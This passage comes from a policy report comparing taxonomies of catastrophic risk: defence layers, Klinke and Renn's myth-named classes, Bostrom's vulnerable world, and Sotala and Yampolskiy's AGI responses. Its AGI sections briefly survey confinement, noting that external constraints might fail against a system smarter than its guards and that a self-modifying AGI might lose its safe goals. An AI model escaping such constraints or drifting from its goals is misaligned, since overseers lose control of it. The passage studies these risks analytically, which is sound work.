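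The formula for p also covers only extinction. With the same figures, the probability of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, twenty times the probability of extinction, and halving e does not change it. A government that cares mainly about preventing a global catastrophe therefore has more reason to favour prevention and the response layer than the formula implies. However, some resilience measures, such as food reserves, would also save many lives in a catastrophe that humanity would survive anyway.

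### Should a government fund all three layers?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large budget should fund all three layers, except any layer that money can hardly improve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, so they would spend on deflection and food production but not on the layer in between.

Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they appeal to diminishing returns. Once the cheapest improvements to one layer run out, money does as much good in another. They do not specify how fast a layer's failure probability falls with spending, though they suggest that assuming a particular form for this relationship could be informative. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, show that the advice depends heavily on that form.

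Suppose that each failure probability falls as a power of spending. If a government spends x on prevention, y on the response layer and z on resilience, then c is proportional to x^(−α), g to y^(−β) and e to z^(−γ). The exponents measure how much good money does. With an exponent of 1, doubling the spending halves the failure probability; with an exponent of 0.5, doubling it cuts the probability by about 29%. The lowest p for a fixed budget comes where

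α/x = β/y = γ/z

so each layer's share of the budget is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. If these are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a budget of $100 million splits into $50 million, $25 million and $25 million. The starting probabilities make no difference to the split.

This seems to support the advice, but it partly assumes the conclusion. Under a power law, a layer's failure probability rises towards infinity as spending on it approaches zero, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Leaving a layer unfunded therefore always looks disastrous.

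Suppose instead that failure probabilities fall exponentially, at fixed rates:

p = p₀ × e^(−(r₁x + r₂y + r₃z))

where p₀ is the probability without any spending, the e on the right is the usual mathematical constant, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates at which money reduces the risk at each layer. Every dollar adds its layer's rate to the bracket, no matter how many dollars went there before. The whole budget should therefore go to the layer with the highest rate. For example, let a halving cost $10 million for prevention, $20 million for the response layer and $40 million for resilience. A government with $40 million can buy four halvings of prevention, which reduce p to a sixteenth. Splitting the money equally between prevention and the response layer buys only three halvings, which reduce p to an eighth.

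Returns diminish here too in the ordinary sense, since the first $10 million lowers c from 0.1 to 0.05 and the next $10 million lowers it only to 0.025. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halvings are what count. In this example, the price of a halving never rises. Their argument requires each further halving of a layer to cost more than the last, which is a stronger condition than the "familiar phenomenon" they appeal to.

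In a simple example that meets this condition, the first halving of each layer keeps its earlier price, but each further halving costs twice as much as the previous halving of that layer. The first $10 million should go to prevention. Another halving there would cost $20 million, the same as the first halving of the response layer, so the next $40 million should go to those two layers. Resilience should receive money only once the budget exceeds $50 million. This fits a condition in the paper's section on allocation, that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". In the abstract, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues omit that condition and call significant investment in all three layers "usually best".

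Nobody knows which form is realistic, because nobody can observe how often a measure prevents extinction. Halvings probably become more expensive for many measures. For example, the last DNA company to agree to screening is likely to be harder to persuade than the first. But a shelter that runs out of food a year too early may save no one, so a small sum spent on resilience might achieve nothing.

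This uncertainty is a reason to divide the money, and arguably a better one than diminishing returns. Suppose a government has $40 million to spend on two layers. Every $10 million halves the failure probability of one layer and does nothing for the other, but the government cannot tell which is which. If it spends everything on one layer, it has an even chance of cutting the risk to a sixteenth and an even chance of achieving nothing, so the expected risk is about 53% of the original. If it splits the money equally, the risk falls to 25% whichever layer is the useful one.

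### Causes that weaken several layers

A single cause can weaken all three defences, and so change all three probabilities at once. A war between great powers might distract the police, stop health ministries from sharing data and use up food reserves.

Suppose the three layers fail with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02 in good times and 0.15, 0.3 and 0.08 in bad times, and that good and bad times are equally likely. The average probabilities are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and their product is 0.001. But the true probability of extinction is the average of the two products, 0.0001 and 0.0036, which is 0.00185, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by almost half.

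The formula is still correct. A catastrophe is more likely to start in bad times, so the correct conditional values are 0.25 for g, not 0.2, and 0.074 for e, not 0.05. The three numbers then multiply to 0.00185. But the formula doesn't show why g and e are higher, so someone who saw only these numbers would not learn that the bad times are the problem.

Engineers face the same problem with barriers in machines. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two barriers that one common cause may defeat together. If the common cause has probability q, and the barriers otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, both fail with probability

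q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each fail one time in 100 and have no common cause of failure, both fail together one time in 10,000. A common cause that disables both with a probability of only 0.001 makes that about eleven times as likely. The remedy is to build barriers that differ in technology, power source or the quantity they measure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI, where five safety techniques that each fail one time in 100 would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but only if their failures are independent.

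Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly address this problem with the term "underlying risk factors", which covers events and conditions that weaken the defence layers without necessarily threatening extinction themselves. Regional wars, for example, make global cooperation harder. Growing specialisation and interdependence may make it harder for communities that rely on distant suppliers to survive on their own. A global catastrophe can also be a risk factor for the next one, and two in quick succession might cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

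They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to Tenerife, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack contributed to the collision indirectly, by removing the precaution that would have prevented it.

Working on risk factors could be very effective. In the invented example, a policy that turned bad times into good ones would cut the probability of extinction from 0.00185 to 0.0001, a larger reduction than halving a single layer four times. It is unclear whether any real policy could do this, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether governments achieve more by tackling particular risks, whole classes of risk or the underlying factors. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues extend the idea, pointing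 out that researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although these risks can interact and slow stresses can wear down society's resilience to all of them.

Beyond listing risk factors, an analyst who wanted to include them in the calculation would have to estimate how likely the bad conditions are and how much they weaken each layer. Those numbers are even harder to find than c, g and e.

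### Measures that act at more than one stage

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the layers are not sharp, but think that most activities help mainly at one stage. Several measures are still hard to place. Compulsory reactor insurance pays victims after an accident, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention insurance under prevention, because an operator whose premium reflects the danger has a reason to reduce it. A crisis hotline can help leaders prevent a war or stop one that has begun.

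Sorting a measure that acts on more than one layer by its main effect can undervalue it. Suppose one measure cuts both c and g by 20%, a second cuts only c by 30%, and a third cuts only g by 30%. The measure that cuts both would rank second in each layer, but it reduces p by 36% (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), while each of the others reduces p by 30%.

A measure can also help at one stage and do harm at another. Travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. Making people liable for dangerous accidents encourages care, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that fear of blame also leads people to hide accidents, which delays the response. Missile defence may save some cities in a nuclear attack but weaken prevention if rivals build more weapons to overcome it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores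 interactions between layers, both good and bad. To include them, an analyst would have to estimate each measure's effect on all three probabilities before assigning it to a layer.

None of this shows whether a government will adopt a measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their classes identify policies that would reduce risk if someone carried them out, and that free-riding may prevent this. They refer readers to Avin and colleagues, whose classification includes how prevention and mitigation fail. The chance of adoption also affects how best to spend a budget. If halving c costs $10 million but legislators have only a one in five chance of passing the law it requires, halving e for $40 million without a new law may be the better buy.

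## Which kinds of risk call for which strategy?

The three defence layers apply to every catastrophic risk, so planners who use them must still decide how to treat a reactor differently from an epidemic. Some taxonomies instead sort risks into classes, by origin or other features, and assign a strategy to each class.

### Six classes named after Greek myths

A prominent example is WBGU's *World in Transition*, a 1998 report by the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists that advises Germany's federal government. The council classified global environmental risks and then assigned strategies to the classes. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, divided the strategies into risk-based, precaution-based and discourse-based ones. Klinke and Renn had already explained the scheme in a 1999 working paper, in which they called the first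 group "science-based". They judge each risk by eight criteria:

- Probability of occurrence.
- Extent of damage.
- Incertitude: how unreliable the estimates of probability and damage are.
- Ubiquity: how widely the damage spreads.
- Persistency: how long it lasts.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the earlier state.
- Delay: how much time passes between the trigger and the damage.
- Mobilisation: how much fear, protest and social conflict the risk provokes.

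The council's own procedure, which Bundesregierung (2000) reprints with the federal government's reply, is a decision tree. An official first asks whether anyone can identify the possible damage and roughly estimate its probability. If nobody can, the council recommends developing the activity cautiously, strengthening whatever it might harm, doing more research and setting up an early-warning system. Otherwise the official places the risk in one of three areas. Risks in the normal area, such as household landfill sites, are small and well understood, and existing law is usually enough. Risks in the prohibited area, such as a nuclear winter, are so grave that governments should normally ban the activity that causes them. Most of the report concerns the area in between, where the aim is to reduce a risk until routine management can handle it, not to eliminate it.

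In the normal area, analysts can multiply probability by damage, as Posner did. Elsewhere the product can mislead. For example, a hypothetical accident with a one in two chance each year of killing 20 people has the same expected loss, ten deaths a year, as a hypothetical disaster with a one in a million chance each year of killing ten million. An insurer can check the first estimate against a few years of records, but nobody has such records for the second, which is the weak point of Posner's method.

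The six classes describe different reasons why simple multiplication is not enough.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Special feature | Example | First strategy | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear power plant | Reduce the potential for disaster | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquake | Find out the probability | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Some genetic engineering | Improve precaution | Precautionary |
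| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Lasting damage | Persistent organic pollutants | Develop substitutes | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Climate change | Strengthen long-term responsibility | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Strong public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust | Discursive |

The myths make the names easier to remember. Damocles dined under a sword that hung by a thread. A Cyclops had one eye and so saw only one side, and the oracle Pythia gave ambiguous answers. Pandora's box released evils that nobody could put back. The Trojans ignored Cassandra's correct warnings, and the sight of Medusa turned people to stone.

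Each strategy addresses what makes the risk hard to manage. Engineers have already made a reactor accident unlikely, so Klinke and Renn give priority to limiting the damage from one, through technical changes, research on substitutes, and strict liability, which makes operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. For a Cyclops risk, they would first pay for research and monitoring. More research would help less with a Cassandra risk, because people already know enough to act but are putting it off. The council therefore recommends binding commitments and institutions with long horizons.

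### Where nuclear and biological hazards went

Klinke and Renn put nuclear power plants in Damocles. They put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in Cyclops, along with nuclear early-warning systems, because human behaviour makes the probability of disaster uncertain. They cite a study by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt that found serious defects in Russia's early-warning system and nuclear forces. The federal government's summary lists low-dose radiation under Medusa, on the grounds that nobody can show its suspected effect on cancer statistically.

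Klinke and Renn also put AIDS and other infectious diseases in Cyclops. They put BSE ("mad cow disease") and some uses of genetic engineering in Pythia, because at the time nobody could estimate either the probability or the extent of the damage. A pathogen engineered as a weapon could therefore belong to Cyclops as a weapon or to Pythia as a product of genetic engineering.

The strategies fit some of these hazards badly. For Cyclops risks, Klinke and Renn list research, international monitoring, strict liability, compulsory insurance, training, barriers against dispersion and emergency management. Liability may well make builders more careful about building on a flood plain, but it would hardly influence a government planning a nuclear attack. Arms control, the obvious measure for weapons, is missing from the list. The omission is understandable because the council was writing about environmental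 risks, but an analyst who relied on the class alone would miss the measures that matter most.

Classifying risks also involves political choices. Klinke and Renn think experts can do it almost automatically when they agree on the data, but they call it "not a scientific task" and want public deliberation where people disagree. For example, the government's summary lists low doses of carcinogenic substances under Cyclops, which calls for research into their probability of causing harm. It lists low doses of radiation under Medusa, which calls mainly for building trust, and people who live near a reactor could reasonably ask who made that choice.

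### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The eight criteria leave out who might cause a catastrophe and why. Nick Bostrom starts from those questions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation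 as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it cheaply | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials |
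| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | Two states that could each destroy the other's nuclear forces by attacking first |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Burning fossil fuels in a climate far more sensitive than ours |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | Researchers trigger a danger that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that creates matter able to convert the whole Earth |

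Most of these examples are imaginary, but Type-0 has partial precedents. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded correctly that it could not. In 1954, their successors predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield six megatons, but it yielded 15. An error that large in the earlier calculation might have had far worse consequences.

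### From type to response

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Policing is the main answer to easy nukes. The threat of punishment will not deter someone who is willing to die, and one success is enough for disaster, so the authorities have to stop almost every attempt beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people try and the police have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the police have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, it rises to about 90%. Ordinary policing would therefore not be enough. Changing motives helps less in this example. If it halved the number of attackers to five, with the police still at 90%,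 the chance of stopping them all would rise only to 59%.

Police cannot solve the problem of a safe first strike, because they work for the governments that are considering the attack. Even if both governments prefer peace, each may strike out of fear that the other will. Preventing this requires a reliable way to restrain both, which is what Bostrom means by global governance. Worse global warming also requires global governance, but once states have agreed on limits, each can enforce them at home with ordinary taxes and laws.

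For hidden dangers, the most direct response is to restrict research until someone has checked it. Bostrom thinks that halting technological development in general is neither realistic nor desirable, and prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Restrictions on the most dangerous research need policing within countries and agreement between them, because a single laboratory that ignores them may make the catastrophic discovery. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world requires both preventive policing and global governance.

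### Objections to policing and world governance

The most serious objection is that these remedies could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. A government with such a system could crush any opposition, and if it ruled the whole world, no free country would be left to help its victims.

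Bostrom accepts that this danger is real. He argues only that if the hypothesis is true, there is a strong reason to want these capacities, which other reasons might still outweigh. He also suggests safeguards, such as software that hides people's identities unless an investigation needs them, and a requirement that several independent bodies consent before anyone can use the system. These would reduce the danger, but they would have to hold for as long as the system existed. The argument that a small chance of failure becomes large after enough attempts therefore applies to the police as well as to the attackers. If the annual chance of a permanent takeover were only 0.1%, the total chance would be nearly 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years.

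Timing is another difficulty. A government that builds the surveillance system now accepts its drawbacks for a technology that may never appear. If it waits, instructions for an easily made weapon could spread around the world before it installs the first cameras. Bostrom considers preparing a system that a government could switch on when needed, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. A narrower option is to control a scarce ingredient or service. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order for everyone else. This works only as long as the dangerous technology depends on something scarce, and in Bostrom's worst case it doesn't.

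Sceptics of global governance can also point out that great powers are least likely to give up control where their survival is at stake, and Bostrom's proposal requires them to do so in those cases. He replies that governance need not mean a single world government, and that better coordination would bring other benefits, such as fewer wars and arms races. Those benefits make the goal more attractive, but the prospect of them has long failed to persuade the great powers.

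The two remedies may also interfere with each other. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) points out that AI-assisted surveillance could help stop rogue actors from engineering a pandemic, but could also reveal where a rival keeps its supposedly secure nuclear forces. In Bostrom's terms, a defence against "easy nukes" could make a first strike look safer.

### Looking beyond the hazard

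Klinke and Renn, like Bostrom, mostly ask what makes a technology or its users dangerous. Two other schemes focus more on the affected society.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues) breaks each scenario into three parts: the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the way people fail to prevent or mitigate it. After a large asteroid impact, for example, the food system fails, dust in the atmosphere spreads the damage, and people failed to prevent the impact because they lacked the technology to deflect the asteroid.

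Comparing scenarios part by part reveals shared responses that a list of hazards would put under separate entries. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war can all block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest that ways of producing food without much sun may deserve more attention than any one of these hazards would justify. They draw a similar conclusion about keeping society running when a pandemic restricts human contact, and about protecting critical digital systems from both error and malice. They add that usefulness against several risks doesn't by itself make a measure a priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost still matter.

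The third part of the scheme is the most useful for policy because it separates scenarios that look the same in a list of hazards. One pandemic may begin because a government spent too little on veterinary surveillance, and another because a virus escaped from a laboratory. Avin and colleagues would look for the causes of the escape in individual mistakes, in poor incentives or too few staff at the institution, and in weak monitoring above it. Their example of an institutional failure is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Separating those two roles is an important response that does not depend on the physics of reactors.

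Liu and colleagues borrow their approach from disaster studies and write it as an equation:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone is exposure. Liu and colleagues do not measure these quantities, so the equation works better as a checklist than as a formula. Analysts can use it to remember that a small shock to a fragile society could end as badly as a large shock to a robust one.

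They sort both vulnerability and exposure by how people come to have them:

- Ontological: it comes with being human on Earth. Everyone needs food and air, for instance, and legislators can't change that.
- Passive (for exposure, "indirect"): for vulnerability, people have failed to act, for example by not building a defence against asteroids.
- Active (for exposure, "direct"): for vulnerability, people have acted without enough care. Farmers across the world grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered crop disease could cause great damage.
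- Intentional: people accept the danger for the sake of something else. An intelligence service may keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software because it hopes to exploit the flaw itself.

The intentional class is particularly helpful for nuclear weapons. Liu and colleagues describe a US posture that combines centralised launch authority, warning systems that can fail, and "launch-on-warning", which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. Better sensors would make false alarms less likely but leave the policy in place. Governments keep the policy because they think readiness deters an attack. Liu and colleagues quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that weapons with no chance of going off would deter nobody. If he was right, some of the danger is deliberate, and the response has to include persuading governments that they can deter each other with slower procedures.

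Governments could also reduce exposure by keeping a "winter-safe" deterrent, an arsenal too small to cause a nuclear winter. This would not prevent every nuclear war, but it could stop one from starving countries that took no part in it. Liu and colleagues also recommend social measures that a search for technical fixes might miss, such as diversifying infrastructure and building public trust. People who distrust the authorities may ignore their instructions in a disaster.

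Their categories are untidy. They class global infrastructure such as the internet as an exposure, but flaws in its components as vulnerabilities. They also put "misaligned" AI among the intentional vulnerabilities, although a misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They concede that neither vulnerability nor exposure would matter much for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable.

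### Can a technology belong to one class?

Nuclear technology belongs to more than one class of risk, which makes it harder to apply a scheme that assigns a strategy to each class. The table compares a reactor accident with two ways a nuclear war could begin.

| | Reactor accident | Deliberate nuclear war | War after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Failed equipment or human error | A decision to attack | A mistaken belief that an attack has begun |
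| Evidence on probability | Engineering studies and operating records | Judgements about leaders and politics | Records of warning failures, plus judgements about leaders |
| Extent of damage | Mostly regional | Possibly global | Possibly global |
| Klinke and Renn | Damocles | Cyclops | Cyclops |
| Bostrom | Too small to count | Safe first strike, if attacking first pays | No clear place |
| Liu and colleagues | Indirect exposure | Intentional exposure | Intentional vulnerability |
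| Direct response | Safer design and containment | Arms control and deterrence | More time to decide and reliable communication |

The reactor accident differs from both wars on almost every criterion, and governments already regulate reactors and weapons separately. The two wars are harder to tell apart, because the damage is equally widespread, lasting and irreversible however the war began. Klinke and Renn's taxonomy has no criterion for intention, so both wars fall into the Cyclops class and receive the same strategies.

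A measure that makes deliberate nuclear war less likely can make accidental nuclear war more likely. Launch-on-warning may discourage a deliberate attack, because an enemy cannot expect to destroy the missiles on the ground, but it also gives leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Treating nuclear war as one risk with one strategy overlooks this conflict.

Climate change also falls into more than one class in the German scheme. Gradual warming belongs to the Cassandra class, while Klinke and Renn put sudden, self-reinforcing warming in the Pythia class. The federal government's summary lists a collapse of the Gulf Stream under Cyclops but puts a collapse of ocean circulation in the prohibited area.

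The obvious remedy is to classify scenarios instead of technologies, but the number of classes then grows quickly. Even if each of the eight criteria could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn kept six classes because many combinations rarely occur and too many classes would be useless for setting priorities. Avin and colleagues similarly left failures of prevention and mitigation out of their main table because including them would have split each scenario into many smaller ones.

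A reasonable compromise is to divide a risk only where the division changes what someone should do. For example, people who set the rules for launching missiles have to distinguish a deliberate attack from a false alarm, but those storing grain for a year without harvests can treat nuclear and volcanic winters as the same risk.

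## Is the safeguard in society, around the technology or inside it?

Suppose a government worries that a dangerous virus will escape from a laboratory. It could restrict the research, insist on a better-sealed laboratory, or require the researchers to use a weakened strain that can't cause serious disease. All three measures could be regulations to prevent the same accident, but they differ in whether the safeguard is in society, around the virus or inside it.

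Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, used this distinction to sort proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of tasks. Their survey appeared online in December 2014, years before companies offered general-purpose AI to the public. It concentrates on the danger that an AGI might act in ways its creators did not intend, not on people misusing one. The three categories are:

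- Societal proposals, which concern what governments, researchers and the public should do.
- External constraints, which limit from outside what an AGI can do.
- Internal constraints, which designers build into an AGI so that it wants to act safely or is easier to control.

### Five kinds of societal proposal

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the societal proposals into five groups. One is to do nothing, which this report doesn't count as a response, but they were mapping a debate as well as a set of measures. They argue that anyone who ignores the risk must be confident of at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They reject the last claim and doubt the others. They note that most people consider asteroid defence worth studying, although even a high estimate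 puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact at about 0.1% per century.

Another group of proposals would integrate AGIs with society, either through laws and economic arrangements that make it worthwhile for them to respect people, or by fostering good values that they could absorb. The economic version relies on AGIs gaining more from trading with people than from replacing them. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond with the example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under two million in 1924. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

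The proposals to regulate research have four subdivisions:

- Review boards examine risky projects and can supervise, restrict or ban them. Posner's federal board is one of the examples.
- Encouragement of safety research mostly means funding it.
- Differential technological progress is Bostrom's idea of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones.
- International mass surveillance would check that nobody is building a forbidden system in secret.

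"Regulate research" is a loose label for these responses. John McGinnis, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite under safety research, wanted governments to fund that research instead of regulating AGI.

The group introduced as merging with machines appears later in the survey under the broader heading "enhance human capabilities". Its supporters hope people could keep pace with AGIs by connecting their brains to computers or running human minds on computers. Proposals in the last group, relinquishment, would abandon the technology by outlawing AGI or restricting powerful hardware.

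### Which proposals they favoured

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging with machines, confining an AGI to a restricted environment, systems that only answer questions, and designs with deliberate weaknesses that make an AGI easier to control. For the long term, they preferred systems that learn human values, with human-like designs as a less reliable alternative. They also agreed with those who saw funding for safety research as the primary solution. They rejected relinquishment because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that people had given up for good.

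External constraints may work only for a while, because they might contain an AI system of limited intelligence but not one far more intelligent than its guards. Confinement also makes a system less useful, which gives its owners a reason to release it. Cheap, ready-made constraints could still help, because a team that cared little about safety might install them anyway, though it might then think it had done enough.

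The boundary between external and internal constraints is not sharp. Deliberate weaknesses are internal constraints, but they only help people who also have some outside means of control. Using AGIs to police one another is classed as an external constraint, but Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that it is really a variant of internal constraints, because most of the AGIs doing the policing would already have to be safe.

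### How later taxonomies changed the categories

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cited the survey as an extensive earlier one but organised the field by problem, such as giving a system the right goals or making sure it lets people correct it. It then covered design ideas and public policy. This arrangement made the old boundary between measures inside a system and measures around it less important, because a problem such as security may need both.

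The taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in December 2025 shows a bigger change. Besides governance and oversight, its categories are operational processes (295 of the 831 measures, or 36%), transparency and accountability (171, or 21%), and technical and security measures (101, or 12%). Operational processes include testing, control over who may use a system, staged release, monitoring and incident response. Many of these measures apply only to a product that a company has released or is about to release, whereas Sotala and Yampolskiy were writing about systems that nobody had built.

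Internal constraints make up 17 of the 34 most specific entries in Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary table, but less than 6% of the 831 measures in Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues put nine measures under "model alignment", which covers methods of making AI follow human values and intentions, and 38 under "model safety engineering", which covers technical limits on a model's behaviour. The shares differ partly because Sotala and Yampolskiy collected researchers' ideas, while Saeri and colleagues collected measures from practical frameworks. One entry can also stand for a whole field of research.

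The societal category changed too. Much of what Saeri and colleagues call governance happens within a company, such as board oversight, whistleblower protection and conflict-of-interest rules. They acknowledge that their documents focus less on regulators, users and affected communities. None of their 23 subcategories covers merging with machines, and the closest to relinquishment covers protocols that restrain decisions about developing and deploying more capable models.

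Wider society has since become more prominent again. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had three areas (risk assessment, development and control) and placed research on societal resilience within control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its "resilience" includes incident response, so it is broader than the defence layer of that name.

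Other recent schemes sort by different principles. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) arranges technical safeguards by stage of development and use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has separate taxonomies for the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists example methods alphabetically. One of them, "ecosystem monitoring", includes tracking computing hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed hardware mainly as something to restrict. Tracking is milder, but both measures rely on advanced AI needing physical equipment.

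### The hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls, a standard tool in workplace safety, sorts measures by where they act into five steps, from the most to the least reliable. The table applies it to a laboratory that studies a dangerous pathogen and adds the nearest category from the 2014 survey.

| Step | Example | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop the research | Societal (relinquishment) |
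| Substitute something safer | Use a weakened strain | Internal |
| Engineer a barrier | Seal the rooms and filter the air | External |
| Administer rules | Train staff and require permits | Societal (regulation) |
| Protect the worker | Provide masks and gloves | No clear place |

The higher steps depend less on people doing the right thing every day. For example, using a harmless strain protects a technician even if she forgets her mask.

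Sotala and Yampolskiy's long-term preference for internal over external constraints fits this ranking, since substitution comes above engineering. Their societal category doesn't fit, because it includes both elimination, at the top, and administrative rules, near the bottom. A reader therefore can't tell from the category alone how reliable a societal measure is likely to be.

They also rejected elimination, the measure engineers would try first. This conflicts with the engineers' hierarchy less than it seems, because the hierarchy ranks measures that people are able to take. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies ideas from safety engineering to AI, also puts elimination first but accepts that it may be impossible. Its nuclear example is a radioactive spill, which always remains possible to some degree while a plant operates, so the operator could eliminate the risk only by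 closing the plant.

A shorter version of the hierarchy, from an international standard, is closer to the survey. It puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts this idea to AI, arranging safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider ecosystem. Casper and colleagues give some support for putting data first, since they consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from a published model.

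But a safeguard's position doesn't determine how well it works. A slightly weakened virus in an ordinary room could be more dangerous than the original in a maximum-containment laboratory. The hierarchy also suits a workplace, where one employer can usually decide on all five steps, but nobody has that authority over every laboratory or AI developer in the world.

### The three categories applied to pathogens, reactors and weapons

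The distinction between external and internal constraints has clear counterparts in the older domains:

| | Pathogens | Reactors | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Review of dangerous experiments | Licensing and compulsory insurance | Arms treaties |
| External | Containment laboratories | Containment buildings | Guarded stores |
| Internal | Weakened strains | Passively safe designs | Coded locks |

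A passively safe reactor cools its fuel through physical effects such as gravity and the natural circulation of water, so it can stay safe for a time even if the pumps fail and nobody intervenes.

The category of internal constraints transfers between domains, but the mechanisms within it don't. Weakening a strain or redesigning a reactor changes how much harm the technology can do. A coded lock changes only who can use the weapon, which is just as destructive once unlocked. Although the lock is inside the weapon, it does much the same job as the guards outside the store. The internal constraints in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey mostly concern what an AGI tries to do, and neither a lock nor a weakened virus has an equivalent of that.

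Some of their worries do have parallels. They feared that an AGI able to modify itself might lose the goals that made it safe. Similarly, the weakened poliovirus in the oral vaccine has occasionally regained the ability to cause paralysis while spreading among people with little immunity. A passively safe reactor doesn't have this problem because it relies on gravity, which doesn't change, although its pipes and valves still need maintenance.

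Their point about usefulness also applies more to some technologies than to others. Scientists can't learn everything about a dangerous strain from a harmless one, so some will want to work with the original. A military commander may resist a lock that could delay an authorised launch. A reactor's owner has less to lose, because a safer design can produce the same electricity, even if it costs more to build.

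The societal category is too broad for the older domains. At least seven of this report's ten running examples belong in it, from warhead treaties to food reserves. Yet its five groups have no obvious place for a crisis hotline, wastewater surveillance or stored grain, since none of these restricts research or abandons a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy subdivided the design of AGI in detail but had no group for helping people survive a catastrophe.

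Relinquishment has the strongest precedent among the five groups, because most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the sociologist James Hughes, who thinks this precedent is a bad model for AGI because no country has given up peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research. They add that AGI research would have no clear line between safe and dangerous work. The line is imperfect in biology too, but a government can ban biological weapons without banning vaccine research.

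### Hazards without aims

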